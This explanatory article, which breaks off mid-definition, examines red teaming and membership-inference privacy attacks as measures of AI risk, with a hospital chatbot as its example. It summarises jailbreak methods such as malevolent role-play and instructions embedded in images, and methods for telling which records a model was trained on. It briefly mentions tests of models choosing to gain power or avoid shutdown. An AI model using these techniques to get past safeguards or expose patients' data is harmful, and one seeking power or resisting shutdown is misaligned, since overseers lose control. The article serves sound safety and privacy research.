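# Red teaming and privacy attacks as measures of AI risk

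## What the two kinds of test are and what risk means

Red teaming and membership inference are two ways of testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system by attacking it. A red team tries to make the system misbehave, for example by giving dangerous advice. Membership inference is a privacy attack that tries to determine whether a particular record, such as one patient's letter, was in the data the system learned from. Organisations run both kinds of attack on their own systems and often report the result as a number. Researchers disagree about how well that number measures risk.

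An imaginary hospital chatbot will serve as the example. The hospital starts with a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another, and fine-tunes it, or trains it further, on messages that patients have sent to its clinics. The chatbot answers questions about appointments, symptoms and medicines. The hospital worries that someone could get the chatbot to give harmful answers, and that the chatbot could reveal whose messages it was trained on.

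### Red teaming

Red teaming a system means testing its safety and security by "methodically probing it as an adversary would", as Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues put it in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). They trace the name to US war games of the Cold War, in which some of a force's own members played the enemy, presumed to be the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) goes back further, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for its opponent. In both accounts, the practice later spread from the military to computer security, where *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* credits the US National Security Agency with the first red teams, in the 1980s. For that field, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a "group of people authorized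 and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack", as quoted in *Red Teaming with Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cyberattacks* (2025).

Unlike a computer-security red team, which breaks into systems, an AI red team mostly types messages to a chatbot, trying to provoke hateful, false or dangerous output before an ordinary user does so, on purpose or by accident. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) treats AI red teaming as a specialised branch of the older field of computer-security red teaming and urges AI red teams to attack the non-AI parts of a system too. At the hospital, those parts would include the login page and the patient database behind the chatbot, which typed questions alone might never test.

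Suppose the hospital's team writes down 200 attack goals, each a specific thing the tester tries to get the system to do, such as advising a patient to stop taking a prescribed blood thinner without asking a doctor. The team also needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The attacker might be a member of the public with an ordinary patient account, one free evening and no view of the model's inner workings. An employee who can edit the chatbot's hidden instructions would call for a different threat model, and the same 200 goals could well give a different result. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) lists the threat model among the things to settle for any such exercise, along with the object under test, the safeguards already in place, the weakness the team is looking for and the criteria for success.

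The results of red teaming depend a good deal on which goals the testers choose. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design, build or reuse collections of attack prompts. They concluded that testers define what counts as harm through their choices of prompts, categories and metrics. Two well-known collections define it differently. In HH-RLHF, from the AI company Anthropic, harm is whatever human raters marked as the more harmful output. In AdvBench, a set of 500 hostile strings, it is whatever violates a model's safety constraints. A hospital that used either collection would probably learn little about risks involving blood thinners.

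A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether each attack worked. The hospital could ask a pharmacist to read all 200 answers, write a rule that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, or give the answers to a second language model with written criteria. The attack success rate is the share of goals that the judge counts as met. If the team tries each goal once and the judge counts 30 successes, the rate is 30/200, or 15%.

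In manual testing, people write the attacks, read the replies and adjust their attacks in response. Gillespie and colleagues describe three different arrangements. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Anthropic paid several hundred untrained crowdworkers to attack an early chatbot and assess its answers. Over 2,000 volunteers attacked leading models at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023.

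In automated testing, software does these jobs. NIST's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2 (2025), describes a set-up with three models: an attacker that writes prompts, a target that answers them, and a judge. The judge's verdicts can serve as the reward for training the attacker, so no person has to refine the prompts. A hospital could run thousands of attacks overnight this way, but its attack success rate would then be calculated from verdicts that nobody had read.

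### Membership inference

Researchers define success in membership inference through a guessing game between an attacker and a challenger. The game could run as follows for the hospital chatbot.

1. The challenger collects patient messages and tosses a coin for each. Heads puts the message in the training data; tails leaves it out.
2. The challenger fine-tunes the chatbot on the "in" messages only.
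3. The attacker receives one message and may query the chatbot, but does not see the coin.
4. The attacker guesses "in" or "out" from the chatbot's behaviour.
5. The challenger checks the guess against the coin, and the two repeat the game with many messages.

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the text it trains on, so an attacker can use that probability to guess whether a text was in the training data. A common measure is perplexity, which for a message of N words is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p), where p is the probability the model gave each word given the words before it. The perplexity is 4 if every word had probability 1/4, and 20 if every word had probability 1/20. The simplest attack guesses that a text was in the training data whenever its perplexity falls below a fixed threshold. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, point out that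 this attack produces false alarms because a good language model also predicts much unseen text well.

Two rates measure the attacker's success. The true positive rate is the share of "in" messages that the attacker flags as "in", and the false positive rate is the share of "out" messages that the attacker wrongly flags as "in". With 1,000 messages of each kind, a cautious attacker who flags 60 "in" messages and 10 "out" messages has a true positive rate of 6% and a false positive rate of 1%. A bolder attacker who flags 500 and 350 has rates of 50% and 35%. The bolder attacker guesses correctly more often overall (57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5%). But a patient has more to fear from being flagged by the cautious attacker, because 86% of that attacker's flags are correct, compared with 59% of the bolder attacker's.

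Those percentages depend on the coin toss, which makes each message equally likely to have been in the training data or not. If the attacker held 100,000 messages and only 1,000 had been used in training, the cautious attack would correctly flag 60 messages and wrongly flag 990.

The idea is older than chatbots. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that they could detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even where that person supplied less than 0.1% of it. They used hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where people commonly differ. At each marker they compared the person's value Y with the frequency M in the mixture and the frequency Pop in a reference population of similar ancestry:

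D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

If Y is 1, the reference frequency is 0.40 and the mixture frequency is 0.41, then D is 0.60 − 0.59, or 0.01. A positive value means that the mixture is closer to the person than the reference is. One marker is too little evidence, so the test averages D across many markers and divides the average by its standard error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of markers. With 500,000 independent markers, an average shift of a hundredth of a standard deviation gives a score of about 7, far above what chance would produce. Real markers are partly inherited together, which weakens the test.

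Geneticists had put pooled frequencies on the open internet, assuming that they did not reveal individuals. Now a person who already held someone's genetic data could, in principle, learn whether that individual had taken part in a study of patients with a particular disease. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) recounts how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, closed public access even to the pooled figures. Some geneticists thought the step came too late, and others thought it heavy-handed. Follow-up work found that the test had high specificity but possibly low sensitivity, meaning that it produced few false positives but may have missed many people who had taken part.

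In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016, formally published in 2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues applied the question to machine learning. They could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, which researchers call black-box access. To learn how outputs differ for records a model was trained on, they trained their own reference models, whose training data they knew. Against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had built from 10,000 shopping records, their attack reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively. On Texas hospital discharge records, its accuracy exceeded 70%. The medical result matters because, if a model's training data came only from patients with one disease, correctly identifying a person's record as part of that data reveals their diagnosis.

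In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) says that small hospital data sets are a particular concern because models trained on few patients tend to memorise their data. Eniolade also tested whether AI agents could audit such models. Each agent received a clinical prediction model, patient data and a written specification, and had to program four tests, including membership inference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs, at a total cost of $12 and $8 respectively, while GPT-4o succeeded in 11 of 18. Success meant matching a reference score, so the experiment shows that agents can calculate such a score cheaply, but not how well the score measures patients' exposure.

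### Other attacks on privacy

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the model's training data. In data extraction, the attacker recovers the training data itself, for example by typing the opening of a message that the chatbot completes with a real patient's telephone number. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record and works out a sensitive part that is missing. The NIST catalogue covers these and several related attacks.

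| Attack | What the attacker learns | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a known record was in the training data | Whether the chatbot trained on this letter |
| Training data extraction | The text of training records | A patient's message, word for word |
| Attribute inference | A missing sensitive detail of a partly known record | The diagnosis of a patient whose age and medicines are known |
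| Data reconstruction | Individual records, from aggregate figures or a trained model | Patient records, from published clinic totals |
| Property inference | A general fact about the training data | The share of messages that concern HIV |
| Model extraction | The model's design or parameters | A working copy of the chatbot |

One attack can be a step in another. Researchers who extracted training text from GPT-2, an early language model, first had it generate many passages and then used membership inference to pick out the ones that came from its training data. But a result for one attack does not necessarily hold for another. A chatbot could resist membership inference on nearly all its training messages and still reproduce one memorised message in full.

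Shokri and colleagues count as a leak only what a model reveals about the people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else. If a model has learned that a symptom often accompanies a disease, anyone can apply that fact to any patient, including patients whose messages the hospital never used, so the inference is not a leak about the training data.

### From a count to a risk

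The 15% from the hospital's red team describes 200 attacks on one occasion, but the hospital wants to know about more than those attacks. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, that figure describes the people in the trial, and doctors use it to estimate survival among all the patients they might treat. The true survival rate in that wider group is the target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand.

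For an attack test, the target quantity depends on what truly counts as a success, which range of goals matters, and under what conditions the attacker works. Chouldechova and colleagues write these as s, D and C, and together they make up a threat model in a fuller, probabilistic sense. The hospital's target quantity might be the probability that one attempt by an ordinary account holder produces advice that its senior pharmacists would call dangerous, when the goal of the attempt is drawn from all the medication errors the hospital cares about.

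An estimate can differ from its target by chance, because another 200 goals from the same range would have given a somewhat different count. This variation is called sampling error. For 30 successes in 200, the usual 95% interval runs from about 10% to 20%. With 20,000 goals and the same 15% rate, the interval would narrow to about half a percentage point either side.

Adding more goals does not improve validity, the extent to which a test measures what its users take it to measure. Suppose the judge is the rule that looks for a phrase of refusal. An answer that explains why stopping a blood thinner is dangerous may contain no such phrase, and the rule would then count it as a success for the attacker. The definition of success can also be wrong. Chouldechova and her co-authors imagine a test that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. A judge could apply that definition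 without error, and the test would still not measure safety.

Even a valid and precise attack success rate does not measure risk by itself. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), defines risk as a composite of the probability that an event occurs and the magnitude of its consequences. The framework is voluntary guidance that NIST is now revising.

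An attack success rate estimates how often attempts succeed when someone makthem in the way the testers did. It is not the probability in that definition of risk, because it does not include how likely an attempt is. For example, two hospitals' chatbots might both have a true rate of 15%. One is open to the public and draws 40 such attempts a month, so about six succeed each month. The other serves a small staff and draws one attempt a year, so about one succeeds every seven years. The rate also leaves out the magnitude of harm. It counts a rude poem and a dangerous dose as one success each, and it does not show whether a patient followed the advice or a nurse caught it.

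The same holds for membership inference. Genetic data show that an attack can be feasible without any known case of harm. In the collection by Church and colleagues, Martin Bobrow noted in 2009 that the attack has little power to harm unless the attacker can get named genetic data from somewhere else. Nine years later, the NIH reopened access to the pooled results of most of its studies. According to *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* (Green, 2018), the agency knew of no reported case in which anyone had matched a person to a study in this way, outside research meant to show that it was possible. This is limited evidence that it had not happened, since someone who made such a match in secret would have little reason to report it. Although the attack was the same for every study, the NIH judged some studies riskier and kept extra protection for those where exposure was more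 likely or could do more damage, such as studies of isolated populations or stigmatised traits.

Researchers and practitioners draw different conclusions from this gap between attack results and risk. Some think well-designed attacks estimate one component of risk, which an organisation can combine with other evidence to calculate expected harm. Others are more sceptical and think a successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed attack proves little about safety. Still others argue that harm depends on the people and institutions around a system, so researchers have to measure it where people use the system.

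## The view that attack results estimate risk

People who treat attack tests as measuring instruments claim only that a well-designed test can estimate how likely a system is to fail under stated conditions. They accept that an attack success rate is not the same as a risk.

Researchers can check whether attack results estimate risk by forecasting failures from a small test and then running a much larger one. Membership inference is easier to check, because the researchers decide by coin toss which records the model trains on and can count every right and wrong guess the attack makes.

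### Anthropic's 2022 study

An early attempt to measure red teaming on a large scale came from Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers. They compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. At each size they tested four types of chatbot:

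- A plain language model, which saw one example conversation so that it would behave like a chatbot.
- A prompted model, which saw 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- A model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 answers and showed the attacker only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful.
- A model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learned to write answers that the scoring model rated highly.

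The researchers assigned attackers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking. The best attackers were therefore unlikely to all end up on the same model and make it look weak.

At the end of each conversation, the attacker rated the attack's success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The scoring model also gave every answer a harmlessness score, and the lowest score in a conversation counted as its result. That model was trained on the choices of the crowdworkers themselves, who saw two answers at each turn and picked the more harmful one.

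Larger RLHF models were harder to attack according to the automated harmlessness score, but size made no real difference for the other three types. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types. The main finding therefore rests on the automated score, which Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on. Some of the trend may reflect a closer fit to the scoring model rather than greater safety.

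Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack overall, although Ganguli and colleagues thought that these models often avoided harm by being evasive. The prompted models were no harder to attack than the plain ones, which surprised the researchers because their earlier tests with fixed prompts had suggested that prompting made models less toxic.

To measure how far human judges agreed, the study also had three reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and rate them on the scale the attackers had used. Agreement was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure. About 50 workers had written some 80% of the attacks, but the main results held when the researchers adjusted for very active and very skilled attackers.

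The experiment could compare safety methods but could not measure how often a chatbot would fail in use. The attackers chose their own topics, so their attacks were not a sample from any defined range of goals. They also missed a method Anthropic's staff had found informally, which was to ask the RLHF model to play a malevolent character.

Later work replaced the crowdworkers with language models, whose ability is easier to measure. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that an attacker's average success rate rises linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target, and an attacker loses its advantage once the target is more capable. Four early Llama models from Meta were more robust than this pattern predicts. If the pattern holds generally, the hospital's 15%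 applies to attackers at one level of ability, and the hospital could estimate the rate for stronger ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

A test with 200 attack goals will probably miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 messages. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent once many people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a test in which none occurred.

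A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get a dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. The method therefore uses the query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. In this example it is 0.1%. A tester who sends the query once will almost certainly see a safe answer and record a zero, which misses the small chance of a dangerous one.

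Small elicitation probabilities are common. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models without trying to bypass their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

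If each of n queries gets one answer, and their elicitation probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The riskiest queries often account for most of this total. Suppose patients send 10,000 messages, of which 9,999 have an elicitation probability of one in a million and one has a probability of 50%. The 9,999 ordinary messages together have about a 1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, so nearly all the risk comes from the other message. A test of 100 messages drawn at random from the 10,000 would miss it 99 times in 100. As more people use the chatbot, it receives more unusual messages, and the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise.

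Small risks can also add up. If each of 500,000 messages has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is over 99%. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the total risk was high although no single query regularly produced the behaviour.

To forecast the worst queries, they define Q(n) as the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. They found that the logarithm of Q(n) approximately follows a power law:

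−log Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

Here c and k are positive constants that the tester estimates from the data. Under the law, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The table gives an invented example in which the hospital tests 1,000 messages and the factor is one half.

| Riskiest message in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻⁸ | Test |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | Test |
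| 1,000 | 10⁻², or 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹, or 10% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁰·⁵, or about 32% | Forecast |

In practice the researchers convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the power law becomes a straight line at the high end:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They use least squares, the usual method for drawing a line through points, to fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S(ψ) to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert ψ back to a probability.

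Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. The theory does not guarantee that elicitation probabilities are of the Gumbel type, so Jones and colleagues had to test whether they are by experiment.

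The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. For every query they calculated the elicitation probability, which is the probability that the target model would give one particular harmful answer. They could do this without sampling answers, by multiplying the probabilities the model assigned to each word of the harmful answer. The targets were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with versions of both from before safety training. The researchers then split the queries into small test sets and large sets that represented real use, and tried to forecast the highest elicitation probability in the large set from the small one.

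Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the combinations of set sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some forecasts missed badly, which raised the average error to about a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of only the highest, had an average error of about a factor of 250. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, because they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model.

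A factor of ten is a wide margin. If the hospital's forecast is 1%, the true value could easily be 0.1% or 10%. But the forecast could still distinguish a weekly failure from one that happens once a decade, since those rates differ by a factor of about 500.

The researchers counted only one wording of the dangerous information in the main experiment, which is a weakness because a model can give the same information in many wordings. They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers to each query and counting any that contained a key term. The average error fell to about a factor of 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

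The method also worked for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as for a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. However, multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what a model does in open-ended work.

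### How forecasts depend on the queries

All these forecasts depend heavily on the set of test queries. The line is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample from the same source could give a noticeably different forecast. More seriously, the method assumes that future queries will come from the same source as the test queries. If hospital staff write the test messages in careful medical English and patients write in a hurry on their phones, the forecast applies to the staff's messages, not the patients'. Attackers also learn from failure and change their approach, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts remain accurate when they do. Nor did they check forecasts at the scale of millions or billions of queries, because the comparison would have cost too much.

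Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewrites of a request, with no attempt to deceive the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will behave in use. But when they combined estimates from many queries, they could accurately predict the average and worst-case risk for queries they had not tested. The hospital would need a broad sample of real patient messages rather than a few carefully chosen ones.

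Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure elicitation probabilities with fewer answers. They alter the target model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the unsafe version, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the unsafe version's. Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time. Each such answer then counts as 0.0005 of a failure. In 500 samples the tester would expect 100 such answers, which add up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of 0.01%. With ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 10,000 answers to expect one failure. In their experiments this technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the answers.

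Other work aims to estimate the probability of even rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a tester could find the worst tenth of prompts, then the worst tenth of similar prompts, and so on. Five such steps lead to behaviour with a probability of one in 100,000. The method requires the tester to define the range of prompts explicitly at the start, so that others can see what the probability refers to.

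Provoking failures on purpose can be dangerous if the system is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) raises this objection to importance sampling and uses the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues instead. It also trains agents so that their behaviour on a small set of tasks better predicts their worst behaviour on a large one.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

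Privacy testers have to work out whether a model is confident about a record because it trained on the record or because the record is easy, and a simple attack cannot tell these apart. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) to separate the two explanations.

They developed it mainly for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Suppose the hospital also has a model that reads each patient message and sends it to the right clinic. To find out whether a particular message was in the training data, a tester would do the following:

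1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar messages, so that about half the models train on the message in question and half do not.
2. Record the probability p that each reference model gives to the correct clinic, and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)). The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the raw probabilities do not.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the message (the "in" curve) and another to the scores from models that did not (the "out" curve).
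4. Obtain the same score from the hospital's model and divide the height of the "in" curve at that point by the height of the "out" curve.
5. Guess that the message was in the training data if this ratio is above a threshold.

Suppose the hospital's model gives a probability of 98% to the correct clinic for a message about a rare disease, which is a score of 3.9. The "in" curve has a mean of 4 and the "out" curve a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio is about 6, meaning the score is about six times as likely if the model trained on the message than if it didn't. A routine request for an appointment also gets 98%, but any model can classify it easily, so its "in" and "out" curves have means of 4.0 and 3.8. The ratio is 1, so the score is no evidence of whether the model trained on the request. An attack that used only the 98% would treat the two messages identically.

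The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result in statistics, shows that a test based on the likelihood ratio has the highest possible true positive rate at any given false positive rate. LiRA only approximates that test, because it uses one score from the model and assumes that the scores follow bell curves.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers report results. Earlier studies mostly gave average accuracy, the share of all guesses that are correct. In the coin-toss game, the bolder attacker scored higher on that measure, although the cautious one was a greater threat to patients.

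The researchers found the same problem with a real attack, which guesses that a record was in the training data if the model makes only a small error on it. They tested it on a model trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of photographs it was most confident about. Most of its success came from correctly identifying photographs that the model had not trained on.

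"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. This shows how many people an attacker could identify while making few false accusations. At that false positive rate, a simple attack found none of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, while the paper's own attack, LiRA, found 8.4%. LiRA also found 27.6% on CIFAR-100, which has more categories, and 1.4% of the training sentences of a small language model. The difference between the attacks on CIFAR-10 would have looked minor if measured by average accuracy, which was 63.8% for LiRA and 59.4% for the simple attack.

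### What newer attacks add

LiRA needs many reference models to estimate its curves, and Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for most of their experiments. A later attack, RMIA, needs fewer because it compares the record with other records from the same population. Its score is the share of those records that the tested record ranks above, so with 1,000 comparison records the score can change only in steps of 0.001. Many records can tie for the top score, which makes it hard to set a very strict threshold.

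*Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) replaces the count with a continuous score in an attack called InfoRMIA. When a tester audits a single model, the ranking of records depends on log(p(x | θ)/p(x)), where p(x | θ) is the probability that the model gives to record x and p(x) is the probability expected without knowledge of that model. The tester estimates p(x) from reference models. With only four reference models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, InfoRMIA found 5.8% of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, LiRA found 0.12% and RMIA found none.

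They also question whether a score for a whole text measures privacy. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts containing invented personal details, which were labelled, then calculated a score for each word or word fragment. Some of the texts with the highest overall scores contained no personal details. At the hospital, a message might score highly because the model memorised a standard greeting, and a message containing a memorised diagnosis could still have a low average score. A tester who knows which words are sensitive could tell these cases apart using the scores for individual words.

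*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines LiRA's ratio with comparisons between records. Its attack, PL-MIA, calculates the ratio for the record in question and for many records that were not in the training data. It then compares the record's ratio with each of the others and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the record was not in the training data either. The attack combines these p-values, giving great weight to very small ones, so a few strong comparisons can outweigh many weak ones.

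With 254 reference models, PL-MIA found 13.2% of the CIFAR-100 training photographs with no false positives, compared with 7.6% for LiRA and 10.4% for RMIA. With four reference models, it found almost none, and the older attacks did better. The best attack therefore depends on how much computing power the tester has available.

An attack's result also depends on what the tester knows. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, distinguish an auditor, who knows which records were in the training data and can use them to set the threshold, from an outside attacker, who does not. LiRA's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 74% for the auditor and 67% for the attacker. In this benchmark, which used five reference models for attacks that needed them, a simpler attack based on the model's confidence outperformed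 LiRA even at a 0.1% false positive rate. A hospital that wanted to know its worst-case exposure would therefore have to try several attacks.

### How often a membership claim is right

The share of an attacker's flags that are correct is called precision. As the cautious attacker's results showed, it falls when few of the candidate records were in the training data. If a proportion π of the candidates were in the training data, the true positive rate is T and the false positive rate is F, then:

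precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker has 100,000 candidate records.

| Share in the training data | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 90 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

The attack performs equally well in every row, but the share of flags that are correct varies greatly. An attacker who already knows that half the candidates sent messages to the hospital can be almost certain about each flagged person, while one who starts with a list of the whole city would be wrong about most of the people flagged. Carlini and colleagues prefer to report the two rates because neither depends on the proportion of candidates who sent messages, which the tester often does not know. The hospital can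 then calculate precision for whichever attackers it considers realistic.

Precision is also very sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. In the 1-in-100 row, a true rate of 0.5% instead of 0.1% would produce 495 false flags and reduce precision from 50% to 17%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) found that the actual false positive rate often differs from the intended one when the attacker sets LiRA's threshold from reference models alone, as an outsider would have to. When 10% or fewer of the candidates were in the training data, precision often fell from nearly perfect to much lower levels. PL-MIA may reduce this problem because it calculates its threshold from a formula. In tests by Niu and colleagues, its actual false positive rate stayed below the intended one.

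Jebreel and colleagues also trained their target models with standard methods that discourage memorisation, and LiRA became much weaker. When they repeated the training with different random choices, the attack flagged largely different records at very low false positive rates. The ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable, although the very top still changed between runs. The hospital could not rely on one audit to identify exactly which patients to protect, but it could average the rankings from several.

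They also found that LiRA's success closely tracked the ratio of a model's average error on new records to its average error on training records. The hospital could calculate that ratio after every update without running an attack, and do the full audit only when the ratio rises.

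## The view that attacks prove weaknesses but not safety

Many security researchers treat a successful attack as proof of a weakness but don't treat a failed attack as proof of safety. If a red team gets a hospital's chatbot to tell a patient to stop taking a blood thinner, the team has proved that the chatbot can give that advice, and later good answers don't change this. If the team fails, the chatbot may be safe, or the team may have lacked skill, time or the right idea. Published defences have often failed once attackers adapted to them.

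On this view, the hospital's attack success rate of 15% is a lower bound. If we ignore sampling error and mistakes by the judge, an attacker can succeed on at least 15% of the goals, and a better attacker might succeed on 60%. People who treat attack tests as measuring instruments can accept this and say the 15% applies to attackers like the testers. Security researchers doubt that the hospital can know what its attackers will be like.

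### Red teaming at Microsoft

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products in over 80 operations by October 2024. They distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking, in which testers score several models on the same fixed set of prompts. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they only cover kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. Other teams at Microsoft run the benchmarks, while the red team looks for new kinds of harm and for harms that depend on where a product will be used.

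Many of the team's findings show that an attack is possible without measuring how often it succeeds. In one operation, a model that accepts both pictures and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put the same kind of instructions on a picture. In another, the testers connected a language model to speech software and showed that the combination could run a scam by voice. In a third, they found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool, so an attacker could upload a specially made file and possibly reach the service's internal systems. A success rate would add little to the last finding, because the attack works until someone updates the software.

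Harmful answers are harder to assess than flaws of that kind, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade for severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked or which other prompts would work too. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. The team counts failures where it can. Its software, PyRIT, sends large numbers of prompts automatically, partly to estimate how often a failure occurs. The team also tested an image generator for gender stereotypes by generating 50 images from each prompt and labelling the people in them by hand. But Bullwinkel and colleagues hold that no single set of benchmarks can fully assess a system's safety.

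Other people may conclude more from a red team's work than it supports. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* argues that presenting red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without protecting them much.

### What differential privacy promises

For privacy attacks, the difference between proving a weakness and proving safety can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. The theory is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change what a training procedure produces.

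Suppose the hospital could fine-tune its chatbot on either of two collections of messages, D and D′, which are identical except that only one contains a certain patient's letter. Training involves random choices, so either collection could lead to many different models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of collections and every set S of possible models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

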